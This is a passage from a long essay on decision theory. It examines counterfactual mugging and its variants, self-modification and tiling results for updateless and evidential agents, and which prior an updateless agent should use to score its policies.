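Bob also has to judge character more accurately than the predictor needs to. Suppose that he gives probability x to Alice's true habit, whichever it is, and 1 − x to the other. Her expected loss is then 1/(1 + x)² if she hides every card and 0.5/(2 − x)² if she shows low cards, so hiding is better only when x exceeds about 0.76. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, a predictor that is right just over 50.5 per cent of the time is enough to make paying the better policy.

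The game does answer the complaint that counterfactual mugging is an artificial trick. People often have reason to refuse to say whether they have a secret, even when they don't have one, so that their refusal reveals nothing when they do. Keeping secrets ordinarily involves following a policy that would have helped only if a random event had gone the other way.

It gives less support to paying. An evidential agent that has seen the low card shows it, because showing it loses nothing and hiding it loses 25 cents. The agent refuses to pay the predictor for the same reason. Hiding the card may seem more sensible than handing over $100 partly because people usually keep secrets from others they will deal with again. But Alice plays only once, and Bob is in another room. Someone who is still sure that Alice should hide the card has reason to pay in counterfactual mugging too, but someone who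 doubts that paying is rational can doubt that hiding the card is rational on the same grounds.

### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it independently proposed a variant in which paying leaves the agent better off however the coin lands. The predictor asks for $100 on both heads and tails. On heads, it then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, the agent's winnings are:

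| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Pay on neither | $0 | $0 |

The name comes from the relation between the agent and its counterfactual self. Refusing on heads saves the agent $100 whatever it would have done on tails, and the same holds for refusing on tails. But an agent that refuses on both gets nothing, while one that pays on both is certain to get $9,900. LessWrong's entry reports the claim that the case shows why an agent should consider the counterfactual as well as its own branch.

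That is true in one sense, but it does not settle the original problem. An evidential agent may pay here even after it has updated. Suppose it sees heads. Let c be the probability that the predictor expected it to pay on tails given that it pays on heads, and d the same probability given that it refuses on heads. It pays if

(c − d) × 10,000 > 100,

that is, if c − d exceeds 0.01. The two requests differ only in which side of the coin is showing, so an agent that finds itself paying on heads has excellent evidence that it would have paid on tails. It considers what it would have done on tails because that determines how much money it is about to receive. It need not care at all about the person who would have received money on tails.

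One could weaken the connection between the agent's two responses by having the predictor ask for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, since some people might pay one sum and not the other. If the agent came to regard its responses as independent, c − d would be 0 and it would refuse after updating. It would then get nothing, whereas a consistent payer would get $9,900 on heads or $9,800 on tails. Updating would therefore lose the agent money, but the case would still be all-upside, because the person who pays also collects the reward.

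A refuser has a reason to consider other outcomes in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma and disregard them in counterfactual mugging, though this may look unprincipled when a single rule (follow the policy that is best under the prior) covers both. Paying is correlated with money the payer will get in the first case but not in the second.

Another argument for paying uses a side bet to even out the winnings. Before the toss, an agent that would pay if asked bets $5,050 at even odds on the asking outcome. It then ends up with $4,950 however the coin lands, since it receives $10,000 − $5,050 on one side and $5,050 − $100 on the other. An agent that would refuse and makes no bet ends up with nothing. The side bet requires the agent to know of the game in advance, which Nesov's version rules out. Even if the agent did know, once the coin had landed on the asking outcome and the bet had paid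 out, it could refuse the predictor and keep all $5,050, so it would face the same question as before about whether to hand over the $100.

### Perhaps you are the prediction

The arguments so far assume that you know how the coin landed. But a predictor might find out what you would do by simulating you and asking the simulation to pay. If the simulation is good enough, you cannot tell whether you are the original, facing a real request on the asking outcome, or a simulation that the predictor is running on the reward outcome to decide whether the original gets $10,000.

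Suppose you give each possibility a probability of 1/2, and that you care about the original's money whichever you are. If you are the original, paying costs $100. If you are the simulation, paying earns the original $10,000. The expected value of paying is therefore

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

compared with $0 for refusing. This is the same figure that the policy of paying had before the toss, but the agent has not ignored any evidence to reach it. It has updated on hearing the request, which turns out not to reveal how the real coin landed. Stastny points out that this reasoning is open to causal agents too, and to agents with no opportunity to commit themselves beforehand.

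*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines the corresponding argument in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the simulation expects to gain $499,500 by taking one box instead of two, because its choice may cause the predictor to fill the box.

If you think you are the simulation with probability s, you should pay when 10,000s > 100(1 − s), so s only has to exceed 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. The right value of s depends on how the predictor works. If it runs a simulation only on the reward outcome, exactly one person hears the request whichever way the coin lands, and 1/2 is the natural figure.

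If the predictor simulates you before every toss, two people hear the request in the asking outcome, the simulation and the original, while only the simulation hears it in the reward outcome. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities in such cases. Halfers give each coin result a probability of 1/2, and thirders give each of the three possible hearers 1/3. An evidential agent, which expects all its copies to choose alike, values paying at $4,950 if it is a halfer and about $3,267 if it is a thirder, so it pays either way. The choice of rule can matter elsewhere. Stastny notes that someone could exploit an evidential agent that uses the self-indication assumption, which leads to thirding here, by offering it a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

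Cooper and colleagues suggest that the predictor may not have to run a literal simulation. If something is certain to act as you do, perhaps you should treat it as a copy of yourself, whatever it is made of, and so take seriously the possibility that you are a prediction in the predictor's mind. They show that in a wide range of problems, a causal agent with suitable beliefs of this kind can endorse the policy that looks best in advance. But their methods require the predictor's response to change continuously with the agent's probability of choosing each action. A predictor that rewards only those at least 90 per cent likely to pay does not meet this condition. Cooper and colleagues find that in some discontinuous problems, no reasonable beliefs about one's location will always make the causal agent's choice agree with the best policy.

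The idea that you might be the prediction is also hard to accept when the predictor uses a crude method, such as looking at your past behaviour or your answers to a questionnaire. Stastny adds that accurate simulations may take a lot of computation, so a predictor might use a coarse one that behaves differently from the original. If you can detect some detail that such a simulation would lack, you know that you are the original and should refuse to pay.

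The argument also depends on what the simulated agent wants. If it cares only about money it will receive itself, it has no reason to earn $10,000 for someone else. The predictor could even give it different aims. In Stastny's example, an agent that wants paperclips might have a simulated counterpart that reasons the same way but wants staplers. Neither would care about helping the other, although Stastny thinks this is mainly a problem for causal agents.

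Using a simulation also conflicts with the original puzzle, in which the predictor is completely honest. If the real coin lands on the reward outcome, the predictor falsely tells the simulation that it landed on the asking outcome. Stastny calls this a subtle violation of the honesty assumption. If the predictor never deceives anyone, including simulations, then hearing the request proves that you are the original, and the predictor must find out what you would do some other way. Paying is then worth −$100 again.

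## Would an evidential agent make itself into one that pays?

An evidential agent that foresees a counterfactual mugging has a reason to make sure it will pay. It knows that it will refuse when asked unless it does something beforehand. If it gives up the option of refusing, perhaps by signing the contract that forfeits $1,000, a good predictor will expect it to pay. This suggests that EDT needs no updateless replacement, because an agent that follows EDT would make itself updateless when it had the chance.

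*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two conditions for such a commitment to work. Before the agent learns the crucial information, it must fully understand the choice it will face and have an opportunity to commit itself. Nesov's version of the puzzle meets neither condition, because the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed. The claim therefore applies to agents that get some warning, and the value of a commitment depends on how early the warning comes.

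### What a commitment is worth, and when

Suppose the agent can bind itself at no cost, the coin is fair, and the predictor expects payment from 95 per cent of agents that will pay and 5 per cent of agents that will refuse. An agent that doesn't bind itself will refuse when asked, whether it follows EDT or causal decision theory.

If the predictor has not yet examined the agent, committing to pay has an expected value of $4,700 and staying uncommitted has an expected value of $250, so the commitment is worth $4,450. It is both evidence of a favourable prediction and a cause of one, so the causal agent values it as highly as the evidential agent does.

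Now suppose that the predictor has made its prediction, but the agent doesn't know how the coin lands. The causal agent treats the prediction as fixed, so committing would gain it nothing and cost it $50 in expectation. It declines to commit, and would pay up to $50 to stop anyone else from binding it.

For the evidential agent, let g be the probability that the predictor expected payment given that the agent commits, minus the same probability given that it doesn't. The commitment is then worth

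0.5 × g × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000g − 50,

so the agent makes it if g exceeds 0.01. If committing is as good evidence about the prediction as the agent's policy was, g is 0.9 and the commitment is again worth $4,450.

Signing may be much weaker evidence about the prediction. Suppose the predictor examined the agent a year ago, and a stranger the predictor knew nothing about now offers the agent a contract. The predictor would have expected an agent of this kind to refuse, whether or not it was going to sign. So g is close to 0, and signing costs the agent about $50 in expectation. The same is true if the agent already knows the prediction, because its choice then gives it no further evidence about what was predicted.

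Neither agent will commit to paying once it has seen the outcome in which it is asked for $100, because the commitment would then only lose it the money.

| When the agent can commit | Value to an evidential agent | Value to a causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $4,450 | $4,450 |
| After the prediction, before it sees the coin | 5,000g − 50: $4,450 if g = 0.9, −$50 if g = 0 | −$50 |
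| After it has seen the asking outcome | −$100 | −$100 |

Suppose that, after the prediction has been made, an evidential agent sees the coin land on the reward outcome but doesn't yet know whether it has won. Oddly, with g at 0.9, it would value a commitment to pay at 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000, although nobody will ever ask it for the $100. On the other outcome, the commitment is worth −$100. The average of the two is $4,450, which is what the commitment was worth before the agent saw the coin. A causal theorist will regard this as what the philosopher David Lewis, whom Soares and Fallenstein cite, called "managing the news".

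### Binding oneself for every future problem

An agent can't draw up a separate contract for every predictor it might meet, but it might rewrite its own decision procedure to cover all of them. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal agent modifying itself at time t would make its successor choose whatever a causal calculation made at t would have recommended. The successor does well in problems like Newcomb's that begin after t, but still does badly in those that began before t.

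They illustrate this with a causal agent that will be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent would modify itself to cooperate, since it expects 2 if it does and 1 otherwise. If it misses that opportunity and gets another after the copying, it does not modify itself, even though its preferences are the same, because it now regards the copy's choice as independent of its own.

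A causal agent may even resist an improvement. In the blackmail case where the researcher already has the agent's source code, the agent might spend up to $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse the demand. Soares and Fallenstein would prefer the agent to reason that the copy the researcher is studying will reach the same conclusion it does. An evidential agent can reason this way, provided it takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose.

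Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is similarly unstable under self-modification. In counterfactual mugging, however, the evidential agent has different limits. It can benefit from a commitment made after the prediction, but not from one made after it has seen the coin land on the asking outcome. Suppose it rewrites itself on Tuesday, and that this is good evidence about predictions made on Monday. It will then want its successor to pay a predictor who tossed a coin on Monday, as long as it hasn't heard the result. If it already knows that the coin landed on the asking outcome, it will want its successor to refuse.

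So far, the successor looks like an updateless EDT agent whose prior is whatever its parent believed on Tuesday.

### Why the successor might not be updateless EDT

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that an evidential agent would choose a successor that follows a different decision theory. The successor's later decision may be correlated with other agents' choices even if the parent's choice of successor isn't, and in that case the parent has no reason to let its successor act on the correlation.

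In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the successors play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can deploy either an updateless EDT agent that uses her prior and utility function or a program that never sends anything. Bob has the corresponding options, and Alice thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he deploys the updateless agent. If both deploy updateless agents, those agents will almost certainly make the same choice. But Alice believes that her choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do.

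An updateless successor would compare its two options as follows:

send: −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4,

keep: about $0.

It would therefore send the money, and so would Bob's updateless agent if he deployed one. Alice, who is choosing between successors, gets different figures:

deploy the updateless agent: −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4,

deploy the program that never sends: 0.5 × 10 = $5.

Alice deploys the program. She thinks Bob's successor has the same chance of sending $10 whichever successor she chooses, so an updateless agent would waste the dollar it sends.

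Her answer would change if her choice were strong enough evidence of Bob's. Let u be the probability that Bob deploys an updateless agent given that Alice does, and v the probability that he does given that she deploys the program. Deploying the updateless agent is worth 10u − 1 and deploying the program is worth 10v, so she prefers the updateless agent when u − v exceeds 0.1. If Alice and Bob were certain to choose alike, each would deploy an updateless agent and end up with $9.

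Finnveden suspects that the result generalises. The agent that EDT would choose to become, which he calls "son-of-EDT", would cooperate on the basis of its parent's correlations and ignore any new ones of its own. It would also want to find out more about what those correlations were. Suppose that paying $1 sends the other player $3, and that sending the money raises the probability that the other player does the same by either 0.5 or 0.1, with equal probability. Sending without checking which is true has an expected value of

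0.5 × (0.5 × 3 − 1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 3 − 1) = −$0.10.

If both players check first, and send only if the figure is 0.5, the expected value is $0.25 minus the cost of checking, so they should check if it costs less than $0.25. However, when the successor estimates how much influence others had over its parent's choice, it must not treat that choice as settled, or it will conclude that they had none. Finnveden says he doesn't know exactly what algorithm would do all of this.

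His argument assumes that no agent can predict or observe another's choice, but the predictor in counterfactual mugging does predict the agent's choice. He notes that if Alice and Bob could see each other's successors, deploying the updateless agent would be much better than deploying the program. So the argument doesn't show that an evidential agent would decline to commit to paying. An agent that expects a predictor to examine it tomorrow still gains $4,450 by committing today. But it can get that gain from a successor that pays the predictor and sends nothing in Alice's game, whereas an updateless EDT agent would also send the money.

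### Would updateless EDT leave itself alone?

The same reasoning can be turned against updateless EDT. Suppose that the predictor has already worked out how the agent would respond to a request, but has overlooked the fact that the agent will first have a chance to rewrite itself. The agent's later decision about whether to pay is strong evidence of the prediction, while its earlier decision about whether to rewrite itself is no evidence at all. The agent expects that it would pay if it stayed as it is, so it is 95 per cent confident that the predictor expected payment. It compares

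stay as it is, and pay if asked: 0.5 × 0.95 × 10,000 − 50 = $4,700,

rewrite itself to refuse: 0.5 × 0.95 × 10,000 = $4,750.

It therefore rewrites itself to gain $50. If it were instead deciding how to respond to the request, it would value paying at $4,450 more than refusing. The agent uses the same prior for both decisions, but the decisions have different correlations.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, identify conditions under which an agent would not change itself in this way. In their terms, a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. People had often recommended updateless decision theory on the ground that it needs no commitments, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport knew of no published theorem showing that it tiles.

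Their simplest theorem assumes that two policies leading to the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, even if one of them gets there by self-modification. They call this assumption Policy Fairness. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. Under Policy Fairness the two have the same expected utility, so an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

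The predictor that overlooks rewriting violates this assumption. An agent that rewrote itself to refuse expects $4,750, while one that refuses without having rewritten itself expects $250, though both do the same thing when asked for money. Demski and colleagues accept that any theorem of this kind needs a fairness assumption, because otherwise the environment could penalise agents for not rewriting themselves. They compare penalising an agent for the details of how it thinks to penalising it for being written in C++ instead of Python.

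This is a good answer for the usual version of counterfactual mugging. There the predictor tries to predict whether the agent will hand over the money, so it would take any rewriting into account. An agent that rewrote itself to refuse could expect only $250, and updateless EDT gives it no reason to do that.

This defence is less convincing in general. The predictor that overlooks rewriting has modelled one of the agent's decisions and missed another, without punishing anyone. An agent's choice of successor and the successor's own choices may come from different reasoning, especially if a weak reasoner is designing a much stronger one, and there is no obvious reason for both to be correlated with the same things. The theorem shows that updateless EDT would preserve itself if only outward behaviour mattered, but Finnveden's argument gives a reason to doubt that this condition always holds.

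Demski and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the theorem because it applies to an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. A realistic agent has to do some of its thinking when it reaches a problem. They therefore also consider UDT 1.0, an earlier form of updateless decision theory in which the agent uses the prior but chooses its response to one observation at a time. This agent evaluates the statement "if asked, I would pay", so it still pays in counterfactual mugging.

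UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. When told that this is its second press, it will press red if it thinks the probability that it pressed red the first time is above 2/3. An agent with this problem would have a reason to modify itself, so a theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

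Demski and colleagues prove one that does so without requiring the agent to know in advance what it will later choose, but their proof needs more assumptions. For instance, each self-modification may change only one response, and the agent must be able to estimate how good its later choice will be before knowing what it is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their results as preliminary sketches.

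A later draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows errors in the agent's estimates and argues that, under further conditions, the apparent advantage of self-modification averages out to zero as the agent learns. But it keeps a fairness assumption, so it doesn't cover the predictor that overlooks rewriting.

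## Which prior should the policy be scored against?

The calculation that recommends paying gives each side of the coin a probability of 1/2, but the agent may never have held that belief about this coin. In Nesov's version, the agent learns about the coin and the result at the same time, so the first probability it assigns to the reward outcome is already 0. Anyone who scores policies under a prior therefore has to explain where the 1/2 comes from.

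With the usual payoffs and a perfect predictor, paying is the better policy whenever the prior probability of the reward outcome is above 1/101, so a rough estimate of the prior is enough. MBlume's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* describes a case with less room for error. An urn holds a marble that is either red or blue. If it is red, the predictor gives you 1,000 units of utility, provided you would have given up 1,000 units had it been blue. The marble turns out to be blue, and the predictor asks you to pay. Because the stakes are equal, paying is the better policy only if the prior probability of red is above 1/2.

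You have studied this marble for years, and your credence that it is red has gone up and down. A prediction market has also followed the question, and the predictor shows you a chart of its prices. If your credence was 0.7 one year and 0.4 another, paying was worth 400 units by the first figure and −200 by the second. One commenter suggests using your current probability, but you now know the colour, so that probability is 0 and you would refuse to pay. Another replies that the announcement of the colour must not count, but admits that it is hard to decide which of your other information should. The same commenter compares the problem to hindsight bias in the law, where a court may have to judge how likely an accident looked before it happened.

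### The stated chance and the agent's recent beliefs

The simplest candidate is the chance stated by the predictor. It is the same for everyone, whatever they believed beforehand, and it gives the familiar result that paying is worth $4,950.

But Nesov's coin is deterministic, so someone who knew enough about the toss could have foreseen the result. Abram Demski, in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, notes that on a fully subjective view no coin is really fair, since coins land one way or the other and the rest is our uncertainty. He would call a toss fair if it fits naturally into a sequence in which each side comes up about half the time, with no other pattern he could exploit. This works for coins, but it is less clear what sequence MBlume's marble belongs to.

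A coin's chance also leaves out how the predictor uses the coin. Barnett imagines a psychologist who tosses a fair coin until it lands on the asking side and only then makes the offer. Every toss has a chance of 1/2, yet nobody ever collects the reward. Barnett answers that this is a different decision problem, in which the best policy is to refuse. That is true, but an agent that hears the request may not know which problem it is in. If it gives prior probability s to facing such a trickster and 1 − s to facing an honest predictor, paying is worth

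4,950(1 − s) − 100s,

which is positive when s is below about 0.98. The agent can afford to be very suspicious and still pay, but it needs a prior about predictors as well as about coins.

One possible prior is the agent's credences just before the offer, which it would have used if it could have committed itself a moment earlier. It probably thought a counterfactual mugging very unlikely, but that alone doesn't change which policy scores higher. If it gave the game probability e, and nothing else in the prior bears on the choice, the policy of paying scores $4,950 × e more than the policy of refusing, which is positive however small e is.

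Under this candidate, the agent should usually pay, but the answer depends, oddly, on the order in which it learns the facts. Suppose the agent sees a coin on the table, showing the side on which the predictor asks for payment, and a minute later the predictor explains what the coin was for. Just before the offer, the agent gave the reward outcome probability 0, so it refuses. If it had heard the explanation before seeing the coin, it would have paid.

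Barnett's theory avoids this by going back to the earliest physical implementation of the agent's decision procedure, such as its original source code. The agent treats every event between then and its act as if it were still random, ignoring anything it has observed about those events. The order in which the agent learned things then no longer matters, but the date of the toss seems to matter instead. A coin that landed before the agent existed falls outside this period, so the agent could take the result into account and refuse to pay. It is hard to see why paying should be right if the coin was tossed the day after the program was written but wrong if it was tossed the day before.

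### First credences

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, goes back to the beginning. His cohesive decision theory ranks what he calls comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. In its evidential version, the score of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w | S) × iu(w),

where ic stands for the agent's initial credences and iu for its initial utilities. This is the scoring rule of updateless EDT with a particular prior written in. Its appeal is that nothing the agent observes can change the prior, so neither the order of its discoveries nor the date of the toss matters.

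Meacham is uncomfortable taking "initial" literally, because the first credences a person ever had seem no more authoritative than the last. He prefers ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced UDT, suggests a similar prior. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as one input string and must choose an output. A prior that scores the possible responses to every such string can't draw on any memory.

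An ur-prior that respects known chances gives each side of a coin known to be fair a probability of 1/2, and the agent pays as long as the rest of the prior does not interfere. An agent would refuse if it began life certain that the coin would land on the side for which it is asked to pay. Meacham discusses a similar version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent's initial credences already encode what is in the boxes. An evidential agent takes both boxes in this case, even if it can bind itself. Meacham does not count this against the theory, because the agent never expected to get rich by taking one box.

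Few people could say what their ur-priors are. Meacham has a second formula for agents in this position, which averages over the initial credences they think they might have had:

CoEU₂(S) = Σ cr(icᵢ) Σ icᵢ(w | S) × u(w).

Here cr and u are the agent's present credence and utility functions, and the outer sum runs over possible initial credences. Suppose the agent gives probability x to having started with a credence of 1/2 in the reward outcome, and 1 − x to having started with a credence of 0. Paying is then worth 4,950x − 100(1 − x), so the agent pays if x is above about 0.02. To pay in the urn case, the agent would need an average initial credence in red above 1/2.

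Meacham's theory tells an agent to follow its ur-priors, the credences it had before it knew anything. He first defends this by arguing that judging acts by current credences assumes what is in dispute. He also holds that the theory is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. The theory could do badly on this test, since Meacham himself lists one-boxing in Transparent Newcomb among its counterintuitive results, and many people would say the same about paying the predictor. Barnett objects that Meacham says little about why an ideally rational agent should use ur-priors, and that discarding current credences loses information relevant to the decision.

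### Broad priors and reconstructed ones

An agent with everything to learn would need a broad ur-prior. One well-known candidate is the Solomonoff distribution, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. According to *Embedded Agency*, this prior comes close to the complete foresight that updateless reasoning needs. But it also contains many possibilities besides the predictor's game, and some of them may reward or punish the same policy. Whether the agent pays depends on the policy's expected payoff across all of these possibilities.

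People who discuss the puzzle generally reconstruct a prior from its description instead. Demski points out that for Newcomb's problem one can take the prior straight from the description. The description of counterfactual mugging includes the fact that the coin has landed on the side on which the agent is asked to pay, so the reader has to set that fact aside and give both sides a probability of 1/2. The reconstructed prior recommends paying, and it contains nothing that could interfere with that recommendation, because the reader has left everything else out.

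This is a fair way to state a puzzle, but an agent in the world has no description to work from. Demski says a realistic version would need an agent that has been around for some time and learned about the world, has good evidence that it now faces this problem, and has a prior containing no further considerations that would change its choice. He finds the last condition implausible and thinks that turning a problem into a sensible prior deserves much more study than it gets.

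| Prior | Prior probability of the reward outcome, given the game | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's stated chance | 1/2 | Pay |
| Credences just before the offer | 1/2, unless the agent already had evidence about the coin | Pay, unless that evidence was nearly conclusive |
| First credences or ur-priors | 1/2, if they respect known chances | Pay, unless other possibilities interfere |
| Broad prior over computable worlds | 1/2, if the worlds containing the game treat the coin as fair | Depends on the other worlds |
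| Reconstructed from the description | 1/2 by construction | Pay |

### A being that rewards refusal

*The counterfactual anti-mugging*, another LessWrong post, shows that a small change to the problem can change the verdict. In it, a being called No-mega tells you about counterfactual mugging but gives you no choice to make. It predicts what you would have done if the original predictor had asked you for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

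Let q be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − q that of meeting the original predictor. If neither makes mistakes,

V(pay) = (1 − q) × 4,950,

V(refuse) = q × 10,000.

Paying scores higher only when q is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331. If the two beings are equally likely, refusing scores $5,000 and paying scores $2,475. An updateless agent with this prior refuses to pay the original predictor even while talking to it.

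The agent may well think it will never meet either being, but only their relative probability matters. Paying is the better policy if No-mega is less than 0.495 times as likely as the original predictor. That threshold depends on the size of No-mega's prize, and would fall to about 1/200 if No-mega gave refusers $1,000,000.

Under UDT, No-mega seems to remain relevant even after the original predictor has turned up. One commenter on the post disagrees, because the predictor's existence is now certain and No-mega's is still very improbable. Another objects that an agent following UDT isn't supposed to update, so it must keep the probabilities it had before it knew whom it would meet. An agent could take account of whom it has met while ignoring how the coin landed, and it would then pay. But both prizes belong to possibilities that the agent has ruled out, so an agent that still counts the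 original predictor's prize after seeing the coin should also still count No-mega's after meeting the predictor.

A defender of paying therefore needs a prior that gives No-mega little weight from the start. One could imagine a third being that gives $10,000 to people who would have paid, but nothing ensures that it is exactly as likely as No-mega. If it were, the two would cancel out and only the original game would matter.

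Simplicity is a better reason to give No-mega less weight. Its rule refers to the original predictor's game, so a program that generates No-mega may have to describe that game plus something more. Under the Solomonoff distribution, two extra bits would cut No-mega's relative weight to 1/4, which is enough to favor paying when both prizes are $10,000. If No-mega's prize were $1,000,000, eight extra bits would be enough. The argument is plausible, though nobody can measure the length of these programs.

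Evidence from the past helps more under some priors than others. Demski mentions that people often add a backstory to Newcomb's problem in which society has watched the predictor for a long time and never seen it make a mistake. If the agent scores policies using the credences it has just before the offer, such a record can make the probability of No-mega negligible. Under an ur-prior the record helps less, because No-mega could exist in a world without any such record and still reward agents that would have refused after seeing one.

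### Lizard World

Demski uses a more extreme case to argue that a broad prior can stop an updateless agent from learning. Suppose your prior gives you a 50 per cent chance of ending up in Lizard World and a 50 per cent chance of ending up on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and will reward you richly if your policy agrees with a decision theory that updates. They make an exception for their own incentive, which is itself a counterfactual mugging because you would be giving up money on Earth for a reward in another possible world.

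You find yourself on Earth, where the predictor asks you for $100. Let R be the value of the lizards' reward. Then

V(pay) = 0.5 × 4,950 = $2,475,

V(refuse) = 0.5 × R,

so you refuse if R is above $4,950. You do this although you can see that you are on Earth and know that you will never meet a lizard. If the prior probability of Lizard World were one in a million, the reward would have to be worth about $4.95 billion, but nothing in the theory forbids rewards of this size.

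Demski concludes that the claim that UDT "solves" problems such as counterfactual mugging is somewhat imaginary. An agent needs a broad prior to find out what problem it is facing, but with such a prior, possibilities it discarded long ago can still control what it does.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether this was a special problem for UDT. An ordinary Bayesian agent might start with a high probability that a God who never otherwise intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples. It would then avoid apples all its life. Dai suggested that good or reasonable priors would give such beings a low probability, which would deal with both cases. He thought the real problems here had more to do with philosophy than with learning, and he considered working out what our priors should be part of philosophy.

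Demski agreed that the comparison was important but thought UDT was significantly worse off, because it faces the lizards as well as the God. An updating agent has several defences. The hypothesis of a rewarding God comes with a likelihood function, which gives the probability of various observations if the hypothesis is true, so the agent's evidence can count against the hypothesis. A prior that favours simple hypotheses may either penalise this one for complexity or give it a sensible likelihood function. People can also correct the agent's value estimates directly.

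None of this removes the lizards from an updateless agent's calculation. The calculation uses only their prior probability, so their likelihood function is irrelevant, and correcting the agent's estimates does not change that prior. Demski also doubts that simplicity will rule the lizards out, though he says this is debatable. They might reward behaviour in many worlds, and then a program that generates them would not need to single out Earth. If utilities are bounded, spreading the reward over many worlds would make less of it depend on what the agent does on Earth. But the lizards might reward only agents that refuse such offers everywhere else, and then the agent's behaviour on Earth would matter as much as before.

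Dai's example is well chosen, because a God who never intervenes before death leaves no evidence, so an updating agent is as helpless against that hypothesis as an updateless one. But an updating agent can see that it is not in Lizard World and immediately discards that hypothesis, while an updateless agent never does. Demski is therefore right that updateless agents are vulnerable to more hypotheses. Dai's remedy could still work, but it has to rely on the prior alone.

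One could build the remedy into the prior by limiting how far an agent's behaviour in one possible world can affect its rewards in another. Demski imagines an opponent objecting that either reality limits such connections too, or you are advising people to be deluded. He concedes for the sake of argument that reality doesn't forbid Lizard World, but still sees some value in the restriction as an assumption for studying learning, much as researchers sometimes assume that an environment contains no fatal traps.

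His opponent also suggests that an artificial agent built to serve people should use exactly their own prior. An agent with a broader prior would sacrifice their interests for the sake of worlds they don't believe in, and one with a better-informed prior might refuse trades they would have endorsed. Demski answers that we don't know precisely what our own prior is, and that the real difficulty is deciding which beliefs we ought to endorse for this purpose. A further question is whether an agent may change its prior as it learns the answer.

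### Rigged coins

So far the reward outcome has been equally probable for payers and refusers. Evidential scoring does not require this, because it weights each world by its probability given the policy, P(w | π). If the predictor reads the agent's policy before the toss and biases the coin based on it, the p in the threshold formula for paying is the probability of the reward outcome given that the agent is a payer.

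Suppose the predictor is perfect and gives payers only a 1 in 200 chance of the reward outcome. Then

V(pay) = 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100 = −$49.50,

and updateless EDT refuses. Refusing is worth $0 however the predictor loads the coin for refusers, because a perfect predictor never rewards them.

The predictor could rig the coin against payers without changing its overall record. If half the population would pay, the predictor could give payers a 1 in 1,000 chance of the reward outcome and refusers a 999 in 1,000 chance. Half of all tosses would then land on each side. An agent that used 1/2 as its probability of the reward outcome would value paying at $4,950, but payers would lose $89.90 on average. An honest statement that the coin is fair rules this out only if it means the coin is fair for payers and refusers alike.

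A causal agent that chooses its policy before the predictor loads the coin gets the same figures, because its choice affects the coin. The two theories disagree if something else influences both the coin and the policy. Suppose half the population has a certain gene, including 99 per cent of payers and 1 per cent of refusers. The predictor gives people with the gene a 1 in 1,000 chance of the reward outcome and everyone else a fair coin. It then reads the agent's policy perfectly and uses it to decide whether to pay out.

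Given that the agent pays, the reward outcome has a probability of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006. Paying is therefore worth about −$40, and the evidential agent refuses. The causal agent knows that paying won't give it the gene, so it uses the population average, 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.25. It values paying at about $2,430 and pays. The evidential agent turns down a good bet to avoid the bad news that it probably has the gene, as in the smoking lesion problem, with the predictor's coin in place of cancer.

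### The smoking robots

The usual defence of EDT is that such cases are ill-posed. Evidential agents who knew about the lesion would not smoke, so the lesion could not make them more likely to smoke, and the correlation would disappear. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski tries to repair the example so that the correlation survives.

Suppose there are two types of robot, in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Both value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. The robots know all this, but the part of each robot that forms beliefs doesn't know which type it is. A separate part makes decisions using those beliefs and the robot's actual utility function. A robot can therefore learn its type only from what it does. Each robot also has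 a small chance of acting at random.

If smoke-lovers smoked only by accident, smoking would be no evidence of type, so they would all be glad to smoke. But then smoking would mean almost certain destruction and they would stop, so they settle on smoking only some of the time. According to a commenter's formula, they smoke one and a half times as often as the other robots, which smoke only by accident. Smoking then raises a robot's probability of being a smoke-lover from about 0.5 to 0.6. The extra 0.1 chance of destruction lowers expected utility by 10, which exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking.

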